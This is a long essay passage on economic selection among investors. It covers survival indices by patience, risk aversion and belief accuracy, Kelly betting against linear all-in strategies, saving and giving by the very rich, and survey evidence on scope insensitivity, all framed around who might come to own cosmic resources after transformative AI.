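Suppose a growing economy contains two equally patient groups with the same beliefs. One has logarithmic utility, which means a relative risk aversion of 1, and the other has a relative risk aversion of 2. If they can trade claims on future income, they will trade until the ratio of their marginal utilities is the same at every date, just as Borch's insurance companies trade until that ratio is the same in every outcome.

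The logarithmic group's marginal utility is 1/x and the steeper group's is 1/y², where x and y are what they spend. The ratio of the two, y²/x, stays constant, by the same rule that divides a single person's budget between two goods. If the logarithmic group's spending grows a trillionfold, the steeper group's grows only a millionfold. If the two groups began with equal spending, the steeper group would end up spending about a millionth of the total.

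The steeper group loses its share voluntarily. Its members spend more now and save less because they expect to be rich later, when another unit will be worth little to them. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, a survey of research on which investors markets favour, point out that the same calculation applies when there is no uncertainty. They therefore think it misleading to attribute the effect to risk aversion. The effect depends on how willing people are to spend much less in one period than in another.

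The result is more extreme if Omar's linear group replaces the logarithmic one. At first, his group spends nothing and trades its income for claims on later years. Once it starts spending, it gets all further growth, and the steeper group's spending stops growing, as Ruth's spending on her family does.

Omar may also wait a very long time to spend. If he can always earn 5% a year and discounts the future at 1% a year, investing a unit for another year is worth about 4% more to him than spending it now. The same is true every year, so he never has a reason to stop investing. He could come to own nearly everything before filling a single galaxy. He would start to spend only when returns fell, perhaps because settlers had reached every available star.

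### Patience, curvature and accurate beliefs

People also differ in how patient they are and how accurately they judge risks. In the basic result that Blume and Easley survey, the size of the economy has an upper limit and each investor has a survival index,

ln β − I.

Here β is the discount factor, the weight a person gives to utility one period later, and I measures how far their beliefs are from the truth. Anyone whose index is below the highest vanishes, meaning their consumption falls towards zero. Alvaro Sandroni showed in 2000 that if some of a group of equally patient investors have correct expectations, only they survive. Blume and Easley extended this in 2006 to any efficient division of a bounded economy. Curvature doesn't affect who survives, because once an economy has stopped growing, investors with high curvature have no richer future to borrow against.

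Curvature matters again if the economy grows without limit. For people with constant relative risk aversion γ in an economy growing at rate g, Blume and Easley derive an index that ranks them in the same order as

ln β − I − γg.

Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, also finds that survival depends on patience, relative risk aversion and accurate beliefs. Yan's index has the opposite sign, so the investor with the lowest index survives.

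The table applies the formula to three groups with correct beliefs. Their scores are in percentage points a year, and the group with the highest score eventually owns nearly all the wealth.

| Relative risk aversion | Discount rate | Score with 30% growth | Score with 3% growth | Score with no growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 3% | −18 | −4.5 | −3 |
| 1 | 1% | −31 | −4 | −1 |
| 2 | 0.5% | −60.5 | −6.5 | −0.5 |

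Very fast growth favours the group with the flattest preferences, even if it is impatient, while an economy of constant size favours the most patient group, even though its preferences are the steepest. This matters for forecasts about space, because growth after transformative AI might be very fast at first but can't continue forever if the number of reachable stars is finite. At 3% a year, the economy would grow a trillionfold in about 920 years. If growth stopped then, flatter preferences would bring no further advantage, and the most patient group could catch up over the time that remained.

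If total resources later shrink as stars burn out, steep preferences become an advantage. In the example with two equally patient groups, by the time the steeper group's spending had fallen a millionfold, the logarithmic group's would have fallen a trillionfold. Investors with steep preferences give up the most to avoid having very little, so they save for a poor future just as they borrow from a rich one.

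Mistaken beliefs can reduce an investor's wealth as much as impatience does. I is the relative entropy, the sum over outcomes of p·ln(p/q), where p is an outcome's true probability and q is the probability the investor gives it. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, an investor who thinks it is fair has an I of 0.02, which is as much of a handicap as an extra 2% discount rate per toss. An investor who thinks the same coin lands heads 80% of the time has an I of 0.10. Linear owners who were overconfident about risky projects could therefore lose more from their errors than they gained from their linear preferences.

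### Where the result can fail

The theorem doesn't strictly cover Omar. Blume and Easley assume that everyone's marginal utility falls as they spend more and rises without limit as their spending approaches zero. Exactly linear preferences meet neither condition, though nearly linear ones can meet both. Blume and Easley also assume that investors give some probability to everything that can happen and that they live forever. An owner today can leave a fortune to heirs, but the heirs may not share the owner's values. Longer lives, or trusts that AI systems manage according to fixed instructions, would bring reality closer to the assumption that investors live forever.

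Investors must also be able to trade on every possible outcome. Blume and Easley give an example in which investors can't do this. An asset always doubles an investor's money. One investor knows this, while another wrongly believes it triples. The optimist saves more as a result, and the realist has no way to bet against the mistake. If they start with equal wealth, the realist's share of their combined wealth falls to 1.7% after ten periods. People with false hopes about distant galaxies might similarly end up owning those galaxies because they kept investing.

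The formula also uses a single number for dislike of risk and dislike of uneven spending over time. Trammell notes in his work on new products that people seem to dislike risk much more. Borovička (2011), in *Survival and long-run dynamics with heterogeneous beliefs under recursive preferences*, separates the two attitudes in a model of two investors with the same preferences but different beliefs. For some plausible values, both investors keep a share of the wealth indefinitely. If risk aversion is high enough, an investor who is too optimistic ends up with nearly all of it.

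QuantEcon's lecture notes *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences* explain this through three effects. Optimists earn more by holding risky assets, lose some long-run growth because large positions make their returns volatile, and may save more or less than others. If a single number sets both an investor's attitude to risk and their willingness to shift consumption over time, the combined effects leave the wealth with the investor whose beliefs are more accurate, but this may not happen if the two attitudes are set separately. Borovička doesn't compare linear with sublinear owners, but his results suggest that risk aversion alone can't predict who will own the wealth in the long run.

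### Why some models favour logarithmic investors

An older line of research reaches a different conclusion. In 1956 John Kelly proposed that someone betting repeatedly should maximise the expected growth rate of their wealth, which is equivalent to maximising the expected logarithm of their wealth each round. In 1992 Blume and Easley showed that if one investor's rule gives the highest expected growth in their share of wealth, that investor eventually owns everything. An investor with logarithmic utility and correct beliefs meets this condition if they save at least as large a share of their wealth as anyone else. Borovička notes that the 1992 model takes saving rules as given.

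The assumption about saving explains the disagreement. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and each unit an investor puts on the correct side returns 2.1 units. An investor who puts half on each side earns a safe 5%. One who puts more on heads is betting the difference between the two stakes on the coin. The table uses formulas that Blume and Easley derive for a similar bet, with the safe return added and a discount factor of 0.95. Growth is the typical rate per round, after spending.

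| Relative risk aversion | Share staked on heads | Growth if everyone saves 95% | Saving rate they would choose | Growth at that saving rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 38.5% | −0.1% | 98.6% | 3.6% |
| 1 | 20% | 1.8% | 95% | 1.8% |
| 2 | 10.1% | 1.3% | 94.6% | 0.9% |

When everyone has to save the same share, the logarithmic investor's wealth grows fastest. An investor with a relative risk aversion of ½ takes so much risk that the losses cancel the gains. But when investors can choose how much to save, that investor saves more, and the extra saving outweighs the growth lost to risky bets.

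This advantage ends before preferences become fully linear. With these numbers, anyone whose relative risk aversion is below about 0.45 would always gain by postponing their spending, so no plan is best for them. A fully linear investor would save everything, bet it all on heads in every round, and go bankrupt at the first tails.

The odds in this example also never change, but in a real market somebody has to take the other side of the bet. If linear investors owned a large part of the market, they would compete for favourable gambles until the expected profit disappeared. They would then bear most of the risk without the high average return that makes the risk attractive in the table.

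### The same bet ten times

The danger for linear investors is easier to see in a simpler bet with no safe return and no spending between rounds. Each round is an even-money bet that the investor wins 60% of the time. Someone who stakes a fraction f of their wealth multiplies it by 1 + f or 1 − f, so the expected growth in its logarithm is

0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f).

The long-run growth rate is highest when f is 0.2, so Kelly's rule is to stake 20% of wealth each time. A linear investor who cares only about final wealth stakes everything, because each unit staked returns 1.2 units on average.

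After ten rounds, the linear investor has a 0.6% chance of holding 1,024 times the starting amount and otherwise has nothing, which gives an average of 6.2 times the start. The investor who stakes 20% averages 1.5 times the start and has 1.2 times after the typical six wins and four losses. After 100 rounds, the linear investor's average is 83 million times the start, but all of it comes from a less than one in 10²² chance of winning every round.

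In the 1970s the economist Paul Samuelson objected to treating Kelly's rule as advice for everyone, because someone who wants the highest expected utility may be right to care about outcomes that almost never happen. *The Importance of Unlikely Events* (Eden, Samuelson and Steiner, 2026) develops this objection for investors who choose one policy for a long horizon. It shows that an investor with constant relative risk aversion should apply Kelly's rule to distorted probabilities. With a relative risk aversion of ½, the investor in this bet should stake 38.5%, as Kelly's rule would recommend if the chance of winning were 69%. With a relative risk aversion of 2, the investor should act as though the chance were 55%, while a linear investor acts as though it were 100%.

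Eden and her co-authors write that hopes for extraordinary wealth lead to choices that "almost surely disappoint". These choices aren't a mistake by the linear investor's own standards, but they make the investor almost certain to end up bankrupt. As in the near-far swap, the average is a poor guide to who will own the wealth.

Few owners will have purely linear preferences, and mixed preferences make ruin less likely. Eden and colleagues also study people whose attitude to ruin differs from their attitude to great wealth, and find that such people should divide their wealth between a portfolio suited to good luck and one suited to bad luck. An owner who puts 99% of a fortune into all-in bets and manages the other 1% by Kelly's rule gives up only about 1% of the expected winnings, and after 100 rounds would typically still have 7% of the original fortune.

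### Many coins or one

A single linear investor will almost certainly be ruined, but a large group of them might not be. Suppose two million people start with one unit each. One million stake all their wealth every round, and the other million stake 20% of theirs. The table shows each group's total wealth.

| Case | All-in group | Group staking 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Separate coins, 10 rounds | about 6.2 million | about 1.5 million |
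| One coin for everyone, 10 rounds, typical result | 0 | 1.2 million |
| One coin for everyone, 10 wins in a row | 1,024 million | 6.2 million |
| Separate coins, 100 rounds | almost certainly 0 | about 50 million |

If each person has a separate coin, the all-in group owns about 80% of the wealth after ten rounds. About 6,000 of its members have 1,024 units each, and the rest have nothing. The richest and poorest people therefore all have linear preferences. If one coin decides for everybody, the all-in group has a 99.4% chance of losing everything.

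Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, expected something like the pattern with separate coins. Dwarkesh Patel asked him on the Dwarkesh Podcast whether the richest people would eventually all be utilitarian philanthropists, since such philanthropists don't have diminishing returns and so don't mind risk. Bankman-Fried didn't think all of them would be, but he expected people who want to help the world to be overrepresented among the most successful people and perhaps also among the least successful.

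Sam Bankman-Fried was also willing to accept a common risk. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022), the economist Tyler Cowen described a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of everything disappearing, and asked whether he would keep playing double or nothing. Bankman-Fried first wanted to know that the second Earth wouldn't replace one that people would have settled anyway. When Cowen said that repeated play would surely end in nothing, Bankman-Fried answered that it might instead lead to an "enormously valuable existence". Ten rounds would have a 0.12% chance of producing 1,024 Earths, for an average of 1.22 Earths. Pushkin's *Sam Bankman-Fried Revisited* (2022) recounts how FTX collapsed within days that November and filed for bankruptcy. One bankruptcy doesn't test the theory, especially since companies fail for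 many reasons besides their owners' attitude to risk.

Even when its members bet on separate coins, the all-in group survives only for a while. Out of a million people, about one should be left after 27 rounds, and probably none after that. With 10²⁰ people, one for every star in Bostrom and colleagues' highest estimate, the last survivor would go bankrupt after about 90 rounds. Blume and Easley make a similar criticism of a 1991 paper by DeLong, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann, which argued that investors who take too much risk could prosper as a group while nearly all of them failed individually. That argument holds if there are infinitely many investors from the start. With any finite number, the group's share eventually falls to nearly zero.

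The all-in group could avoid this by sharing its winnings equally after every round. With a million separate coins, its total wealth would then grow by a factor very close to 1.2 each round, with almost no risk. Altruists who all want as many flourishing lives as possible would not object to sharing. But linear preferences bring little advantage when people can spread a risk, because sublinear investors could do just as well by spreading their own money across a million coins, and would have good reason to stake all of it.

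Linear investors therefore have an advantage mainly with risks that people can't spread. For example, a founder may have to keep most of their wealth in one company because outside investors want the founder to share its losses. A group of founders with linear preferences and a common goal can accept many such gambles and share the proceeds. If the risk is the same for all of them, as in the near-far swap, sharing doesn't help. If they staked everything on ten such gambles in a row, each with a 50% chance of success, they would have less than a 0.1% chance of still controlling anything.

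Firms can face the same problem. In a 1999 paper that Blume and Easley describe, Dutta and Radner considered firms that maximise the expected discounted sum of their dividends, a goal that is linear in dividends. Such a firm almost surely fails in finite time, while firms following some other rules have a chance of surviving indefinitely. If new firms try enough different rules and the survivors can attract investors, nearly all the firms left after a long time will never have maximised profits.

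### Patience without linear preferences

Someone may own a great deal after centuries of investment simply because they were patient. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* discusses this possibility under the heading "Long views win". Most people give less weight to benefits that come later, so those who don't will save more and their share of wealth will grow. Impartial altruists have a particular reason to save, because they can eventually help more people by waiting. They might also have more children for the same reason.

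Differences in saving can have a very large effect on who owns the wealth. Suppose two investors with logarithmic utility earn the same return, but one discounts the future at 1% a year and the other at 3%. The patient investor's wealth grows by about 2% a year relative to the other's, so after 1,000 years the ratio between them has grown by a factor of almost 500 million. Neither investor has linear preferences, and the patient one might be someone like Ruth, who wants her descendants to live comfortably for as long as possible.

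Patience and linear preferences may often go together among altruists. Blackorby and colleagues' argument for valuing lives linearly also rules out giving less weight to later lives. Someone who accepted it would be patient and have linear preferences, both of which are advantages in a growing economy. But people can be patient for many other reasons. MacAskill and Moorhouse object to their own argument on the grounds that patient values might be self-interested or serve a misguided ideology. A religious foundation that invests for ten thousand years to build more shrines would benefit from this kind of selection as much as an altruist would.

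We can therefore infer little about what someone will eventually do with their wealth from the fact that their share has grown. To infer that they have linear preferences, we would need to know how much they discount the future, how fast the economy grew and how accurate their beliefs were.

### If the important decisions come first

MacAskill and Moorhouse also doubt that patient people will have enough time to get ahead by saving more. If people make the most important decisions about the future soon, and those decisions last, later differences in saving can't change them. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests that people might lock in values, institutions and distributions of resources this century, perhaps indefinitely.

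How much selection can happen depends on the amount of growth as well as the number of years. If two groups are equally patient, 50 years of 3% growth raises spending 4.5 times for a group with logarithmic preferences and 2.1 times for a group with a relative risk aversion of 2, which changes their relative positions only modestly. At 30% growth, spending rises 3.3 million times and 1,800 times respectively. Fifty years of extremely fast growth could therefore favour flat preferences more than several centuries at today's pace.

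Trade could also move ownership long before differences in saving have much effect, as MacAskill and Moorhouse note. Someone who discounts at 3% a year values a galaxy received in 1,000 years at about a ten-trillionth of one received today. Someone who discounts at 1% values it at about one twenty-thousandth, so the more patient person can buy the claim now at a price that seems generous to the seller. In models with complete markets, people can agree to all such trades at the start, and later changes in spending carry out those contracts.

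Whether an early, lasting decision stops selection therefore depends on what people decide. A permanent ban on selling galaxies would keep the original owners in control. Permanent property rights with free trade could let patient or linear owners buy most of the future within a few years. The essay *contra ai 2040 on permanent inequality* objects to this second kind of future, in which wealth from before advanced AI becomes permanent rights over cosmic resources and some people buy other people's galaxies. If enough people share that objection, governments may redistribute the galaxies or cancel the contracts, and a single vote could eliminate a fortune built over centuries of careful investment.

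## How the very rich save, invest and give

Some people already have far more money than they can easily spend on themselves. If a large budget goes mostly to the preference that levels off most slowly, these people should be putting much of their money into something other than ordinary consumption. How they invest and what they give away may show what that is.

### Saving beyond any likely need

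*Do the Rich Save More?* (Dynan, Skinner and Zeldes, 2004) used three American surveys to test whether people with higher incomes save a larger share of their income. One, the Survey of Consumer Finances, deliberately includes many high-income households and covered the same households in 1983 and 1989. For 728 households aged 30 to 59, the paper calculated the saving rate by dividing the average yearly change in net worth by average income. The median rate was 1% in the bottom fifth of incomes, 24% in the top fifth, 37% in the top 5% and 51% in the top 1%.

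The figure for the top 1% rests on fewer than a hundred households, and its standard error is 11 percentage points, so the true saving rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%. The figure also counts capital gains as saving, even if the household simply held its shares while prices rose. In another of the surveys, leaving out most capital gains lowered the top fifth's saving rate from 18.5% to 13.7%.

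People also save more in an unusually good year, which would make high earners look thriftier than they are. Dynan and colleagues therefore sorted households by signs of lasting income, such as education, earlier earnings and the value of their cars, and found that those with higher lasting income still saved more. College graduates saved 32%, compared with 6% for people who hadn't finished high school. Even without business owners, the top 5% saved 49%.

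Dynan and colleagues think the most likely explanations include uncertainty about income and medical bills, the wish to leave bequests, and benefit rules that discourage poor people from saving. In one of their simulations, low-income households save nothing because the government would support them if things went badly, while high-income households save 17% of their income. But those high-income households earn about $79,000 a year, and medical bills are a much less convincing reason for someone earning a hundred times as much to save half their income.

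*Why Do the Rich Save So Much?* (Carroll 2000) used four rounds of a survey, from 1983 to 1995, to compare the richest 1% of American households with simulated households that save only for retirement and emergencies. Even when the simulated households valued future consumption as much as present consumption, they accumulated much less wealth relative to their income than the real ones. *Do the Rich Save Too Much?* (Reiter 2004), a preliminary draft, also found that a standard saving model fails to explain some important features of the top of the American wealth distribution.

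The behaviour of the elderly rich is even harder to explain by a desire to consume later. People who want to spend everything before they die can buy an annuity, which pays an income for life. The average household over 65 had about 55% of its wealth in annuities, pensions and its home, but the richest 1% had only 10% of their wealth in these forms. The richest households also did not noticeably run down their wealth as they aged.

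Few of the very rich say they are saving for their children. Among 652 households in the richest 1%, only 2% called leaving an inheritance their most important reason to save, and 4% put it among their top five. Essentially none of the wealthy elderly without children reported spending more than their income in the past year, compared with 23% of those with children. The sample included few childless households, and people may not like to tell an interviewer that they are thinking about their own deaths. Still, Dynan and colleagues also found no sign that parents save more than childless people.

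### Wealth for its own sake

Carroll concludes that the rich either value wealth itself or get something from owning it, such as power or status. In his model, a person divides lifetime wealth between consumption c and savings s still held at the end of life. The marginal utility of consumption is c^(−ρ) and that of savings is (s + 1)^(−α), so ρ and α determine how quickly each falls. Because 1 is added to s, the first dollar saved has only limited value, so poorer people save nothing.

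In Carroll's example, ρ is 2 and α is 1. The person saves nothing until lifetime wealth reaches 1 unit. Above that, they divide their wealth between consumption (c) and saving (s) so that c² = s + 1. The table compares this case with two others in which saving begins at the same point.

| Lifetime wealth | Share saved if α = 2 | Share saved if α = 1 (Carroll's example) | Share saved if α = 0 (linear) |
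|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 45% | 71% | 90% |
| 100 | 49.5% | 90% | 99% |
| 1 million | 50% | 99.9% | 99.9999% |

The rich save a rising share in all three cases, even when the marginal value of savings falls as steeply as that of consumption. The surveys measure saving out of yearly income, not lifetime wealth, so we can't look up the 51% directly in the table. A high saving rate doesn't show that anyone values wealth linearly, since Carroll's example uses a roughly logarithmic preference for wealth.

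Carroll lists several motives that would lead to much the same saving. Some rich people love money, some want power, and some enjoy being good at their work and measure their success by their wealth. The oil tycoon H. L. Hunt reportedly called money "just a way of keeping score", and remarked that someone with $200,000 a year lived as well as he did. Others plan to endow a university or a foundation.

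People with these motives would use a galaxy in very different ways. A collector could enjoy owning it without building anything there, so most of the universe might stay empty even if its owners had linear preferences for wealth. Someone who wants power over others might have no use for a galaxy where nobody lives. The founder of a university could fill one with students.

Surveys of individual households can hardly distinguish a wish for wealth from a wish for rank, as Carroll acknowledges, but changes in saving as the economy grows might. Dynan and colleagues note that the aggregate saving rate did not rise over the previous century, although income per person grew dramatically. If people began saving heavily once they reached a certain absolute level of wealth, growth should have brought more people to that level and raised the saving rate. A preference for rank fits the steady rate better,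 because growth doesn't change the share of households in the top 1%. New products could also explain the steady rate, as in Trammell's model, and so could public pensions that reduce the need to save. Under any of these explanations, if everyone became as rich as today's billionaires, ordinary people may not save as those billionaires do now.

### Risky portfolios

In *Portfolios of the Rich*, Carroll shows that wealthy Americans invest a much larger share of their money in risky assets than other people do, particularly in their own businesses. Across five surveys from 1962 to 1995, risky assets, including private businesses and investment property, made up about 80% of the wealth of the richest 1% and about 40% of everyone else's. About three-quarters of the richest households owned part of a private business, compared with 13% of the rest. Those owners typically had more than 80% of their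 business wealth in a single firm.

In the standard model of investment, a person with constant relative risk aversion puts the same share of wealth into risky assets however rich they become, and halving their risk aversion doubles that share. A rise in that share from 40% to 80% would therefore correspond to a fall in relative risk aversion from, say, 4 to 2. This is a crude estimate, because founders often can't sell their companies and a family's home is risky too. But even on this estimate, the rich are far from linear investors, who would put all their wealth into whatever had the highest expected return.

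*Rich Pickings?* (Bach, Calvet and Sodini, 2020) used much better data, covering the assets and debts of every Swedish resident from 2000 to 2007. Risky assets made up 21% of the median household's portfolio, 62% for households between the top 1% and the top 0.5%, and 95% for the top 0.01%, as quoted in Equitable Growth's *Risk, return, and skill in the portfolios of the [Swedish] wealthy*. Because a few years of actual returns depend heavily on luck, Bach and colleagues estimated each household's expected return from the kinds of assets it held. On their wealth net of debt, the top 0.01% could expect to earn 8.3 percentage points a year more than a safe investment would pay.

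Households between the 30th and 90th percentiles could expect returns 4.5% to 5% above those of a safe investment, with little difference between the richer and poorer ones. Many of them take risks by borrowing to buy a home. So on this measure, risk-taking doesn't rise steadily with wealth, and most of the difference in risk-taking appears near the top.

Bach and colleagues found no evidence that the rich were better at choosing investments. They attribute the higher returns of the rich mainly to taking economy-wide risks that other people seem unwilling or unable to take. Fagereng and colleagues, who studied Norwegian households, instead attribute a large part of the differences in returns to skill. Bach and colleagues think the disagreement arises partly because the two research teams estimate the value of private firms differently. The disagreement matters here because we could not infer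 anything about an investor's attitude to risk from a high return earned through skill.

### Selection among the rich

Wealth may make people more willing to take risks, or the rich may be the risk-takers who got lucky. Suppose one person in a hundred would stake everything on a business with a 1% chance of making a fortune, and nobody gets rich any other way. Everyone on a list of the richest people would then be a gambler, but if AI made the other 99% of the population just as rich, most of them would still prefer a safe investment.

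Luck has more effect at the top. Risks specific to a household's investments, such as one company failing, make the yearly return of a typical Swedish household in the top 0.01% vary by 27.5 percentage points, compared with 6 points for one between the 80th and 90th percentiles. Bach and colleagues also estimated that average returns over a generation differ between households in the top 0.01% with a standard deviation of 7.7 percentage points a year. Over 30 years, a household whose return is that much above average would end up with about eight times as much money as one with an average return.

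These differences could concentrate wealth quickly. In a simulation that the Swedish researchers describe on VoxEU, the share of all wealth held by the top 0.01% grows by 4.5% a year if every household reinvests its returns. At that pace, the share would double in about 16 years.

Selection doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, though. Carroll compared American households' answers in 1983 and 1989 to a question about how much financial risk they would take. Those who had received large inheritances in between became more willing to take risks, even if they had said in 1983 that they didn't expect a substantial inheritance. The question doesn't directly measure relative risk aversion, since people may become bolder simply because they no longer worry about paying the rent. But the result is hard to explain if people's attitudes to risk never change.

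In the Swedish data, twins had investments with similar expected returns. But differences in wealth were as closely related to differences in expected return within pairs of twins as in the whole population, so a shared upbringing can't explain the connection. The comparison doesn't show whether greater wealth leads people to seek higher returns, because the twin who took more risk may have become richer as a result.

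Selection also affects measurements of how much the rich give, because billionaires who give away almost everything are no longer counted as billionaires. Andrew Carnegie gave away more than 90% of his fortune before he died, so a survey of the richest Americans just before his death would have missed him.

### How much billionaires give away

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse put the total wealth of the world's billionaires at about $16 trillion. At a real return of 5%, that would earn $800 billion a year. Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or roughly 6% of that income. MacAskill and Moorhouse also report very little correlation between how wealthy people are and the share of their wealth they give away, and within rich countries the correlation may even be negative.

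The 6% depends on the assumed return. The Swedish results suggest that people this rich might expect more than 5%. At 8%, their income would be $1.28 trillion and they would be giving about 4% of it. Total giving also depends heavily on a few people. *Are billionaire philanthropists effective in their altruism?* puts the wealth of the ten richest Americans at more than $1.7 trillion, about a tenth of the $16 trillion. If one of them gave an extra $20 billion in a year, the global figure would rise from 6% to nearly 9%.

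Yearly giving can also be a poor guide to how much someone eventually gives, because a patient altruist might reinvest most of her income and leave the money to charity when she dies. Suppose she has $1 billion, earns 5% a year, gives 6% of that income to charity and reinvests the rest. Ignoring taxes and her own spending, she has about $4 billion after 30 years and has given away about $190 million. If she then leaves 90% of her fortune to charity, her yearly gifts make up only about 5% of everything she gives.

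Some billionaires have promised to give on that scale. Schwab's *The taxpayer cost of Big Philanthropy* quotes a *Fortune* headline that puts billionaires' charitable pledges at $600 billion. It also mentions Bill Gates's promise to give away all his wealth by 2045, which Schwab considers questionable. The $600 billion equals twelve years of giving at the present rate, but it is less than 4% of billionaires' wealth, and donors can delay or break their promises. Some may want to give faster than they do. Bridgespan's *Slow Philanthropy* discusses external obstacles and donors' beliefs and habits, including the psychological shift from building a fortune to giving it away.

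The fixed-fraction model fits these figures fairly well for giving, since the share people give hardly changes as they get richer. It doesn't fit saving, because the share people save rises steeply with income. If a preference is slowly taking over rich people's budgets, it therefore looks more like a preference for owning wealth than for helping others. This is evidence against the hope that abundance will turn most of the rich into altruists. It is much weaker evidence against linear preferences in general, because someone who wanted as many galaxies as possible for their own sake would also save a lot and give little.

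### Fortunes that may still be too small

Even the largest fortunes today are tiny compared with a galaxy. If a star is worth $100 trillion, as in the earlier example, all the world's billionaires together could buy about a sixth of one. A faint linear preference might therefore have had no chance to affect what billionaires do.

A taste for owning wealth can delay spending on a linear preference much longer than a taste for consumption alone. If one unit in Carroll's example is $1 million, people begin to save once their lifetime wealth exceeds $1 million. Suppose they also have a linear preference for creating new lives, and a dollar spent on it is always worth a millionth as much to them as the last dollar of consumption at that threshold. Someone who didn't care about owning wealth would start paying for new lives once their lifetime consumption reached $1 billion. Someone with Carroll's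 preferences would spend the same $1 billion on consumption, but would also want to accumulate about $1 trillion before paying for any new lives.

This person would behave like someone with no interest in new lives if they had $200 billion, but would spend all but about a ten-trillionth of a galaxy worth $10²⁵ on them. The low level of giving today therefore can't rule out a faint preference of this kind. The preference is also very hard to test, because no one's spending would reveal it until they had $1 trillion. Carroll quotes the economist Joan Robinson's complaint that utility maximisation is circular, because someone can invent a utility function to fit any behaviour. He answers it by looking for independent evidence, such as what rich people say about their own motives. Anyone who expects a hidden linear preference to determine how people use galaxies needs evidence of that kind too.

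## Experiments and surveys on whether people value scale

Spending can't reveal a linear preference that people aren't yet rich enough to act on, but researchers can ask them about outcomes that nobody could buy. For example, researchers have asked what people would pay to save 2,000 or 200,000 birds, and whether a happy civilisation of ten billion people would be better than one of a billion. Someone with linear preferences would value the larger number a hundred times as much in the first case and ten times as much in the second, but most people's answers are far from these ratios.

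### Paying to save birds

Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, surveyed 1,205 people at two shopping malls. Contingent valuation means asking people how much they would pay for something that has no market price, in this case covers for ponds of waste oil in which migrating waterfowl drown. Some people read that the covers would save 2,000 birds, others 20,000 and others 200,000. The average offers were $80, $78 and $88, and the median was $25 in all three groups.

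The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the averages in their preferred model. If each group had included about 1,000 people, a difference as large as the one they found between 2,000 and 200,000 birds would have been significant, but still tiny. If people valued saving N birds at ln(N + 1) and made offers in proportion to that value, the average should have risen from $80 for 2,000 birds to about $128 for 200,000. The actual answers were flatter than that, as though most people's concern had stopped growing before 2,000 birds.

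Part of the flatness comes from asking about money. To be strictly linear, someone who would pay $80 for 2,000 birds would have to offer $8,000 for 200,000, which few people could afford. The researchers also discarded answers above a quarter of the respondent's income, which would have excluded an $8,000 offer from anyone earning less than $32,000. They also removed statistical outliers, who were more likely to be in their twenties, have high incomes and belong to several environmental organisations. Some of these outliers may have cared unusually strongly about birds, but including them made little difference to the results.

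*Scope insensitivity* is people's tendency to neglect the size of a problem when they value a solution. The essay *Scope Insensitivity* describes a survey in four western American states, where people offered just 28% more to protect all 57 local wilderness areas than to protect one.

The psychologist Paul Slovic attributes such answers to numbing, in which each additional life has less emotional impact as the number grows. Some experiments even find that people give less to a group than to a single victim in the same need. One explanation is that people hold back sympathy because they expect helping many victims to cost them a lot. If so, an owner of galaxies who could help at almost no cost might respond differently.

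In related work, Slovic and two colleagues found that people give more to one identified victim than to victims they know only as statistics. That finding is now in doubt, because a 2024 study by Maier and others, listed under *Sympathy and callousness* in FORRT's online record of replication attempts, found no such effect. The 2024 study compared kinds of victim rather than numbers of victims, so it doesn't cast doubt on the bird results.

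### Values or mistakes

The people who offered $25 might have accurately reported what they cared about. Someone who wants healthy flocks to keep crossing the country has no reason to pay more to save 200,000 birds than 2,000 if the flocks would recover either way. Someone who wants to contribute their share to a good cause can do so with $25. Both people have saturating preferences, and it would be wrong to correct their answers.

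On the other hand, each person saw only one number and may not have known whether 20,000 dead birds was a lot. *Scope Insensitivity* suggests that people picture a single exhausted bird covered in oil and put a price on that image, so the number hardly affects their answer. They might be embarrassed to learn what others had offered for a hundred times as many birds.

One way to decide between these explanations is to make the numbers easier to compare. In a 2006 experiment by Bartels, people preferred saving 225 lives out of 300 to saving 230 out of 900, although the second option saves five more people. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports that this preference weakened when people reflected on it, which suggests that at least some of them had made a mistake.

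In *Unit Asking*, Karlsson, Hellström and colleagues (2020) asked people what they would donate to help one unit, such as one child, and then what they would donate to help several. Donations for children, animals and the environment were larger when people were asked about one unit first. But the larger donations were not necessarily proportional to the number of units, and people may raise their offer simply because they think the questioner expects it.

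Survey quality also matters. *Estimating the Benefits to Florida Households from Avoiding Another Gulf Oil Spill* compares a probability sample with a sample of internet volunteers. Only the probability sample passed the scope test, which checks whether people offer to pay more for a larger benefit. In *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, Lopes and Kipperberg (2020) asked Norwegians about preventing Arctic oil spills of four sizes, and their basic analysis gave an ambiguous result.

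This dispute has lasted for decades partly because courts may use such surveys to decide what polluters owe. Exxon hired Desvousges and his colleagues after the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill, although one of them later wrote that the company put no pressure on their work. Whitehead (2024) was still arguing with Desvousges and two co-authors about a later study and accused them of misreading the literature. But people can pass the scope test with preferences that are very far from linear. If the sample is large enough, respondents who pay 5% more for ten times as many birds will pass.

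### Is a larger happy population better?

Questions about population size avoid the problem of what people can afford. Caviola and colleagues asked American participants to compare two civilisations that would each last for millions of years, one with ten times as many people as the other. Everyone would be equally happy, and both civilisations would have several Earth-like planets, without overpopulation or resource shortages. Other participants compared civilisations in which everyone was unhappy, and both groups also compared civilisations in which everyone's life was neutral. The table gives the average ratings of 789 people on a scale from 1 (strongly prefer the smaller population) to 7 (strongly prefer the larger), with 4 meaning no preference.

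| Kind of life | 1,000 or 10,000 | 1 million or 10 million | 1 billion or 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 5.12 | 4.33 | 3.71 |
| Neutral | 4.65 | 3.98 | 3.48 |
| Unhappy | 3.04 | 2.56 | 2.32 |

Participants preferred 10,000 happy people to 1,000, but slightly preferred one billion to ten billion. The median participant's ideal size for a happy civilisation was 1.5 million people. Each participant saw all three comparisons, with both sizes side by side, so the lack of a reference point can't explain these answers. Some participants still worried about crowding, even though the researchers had excluded anyone who rejected the assumption that there would be no crowding.

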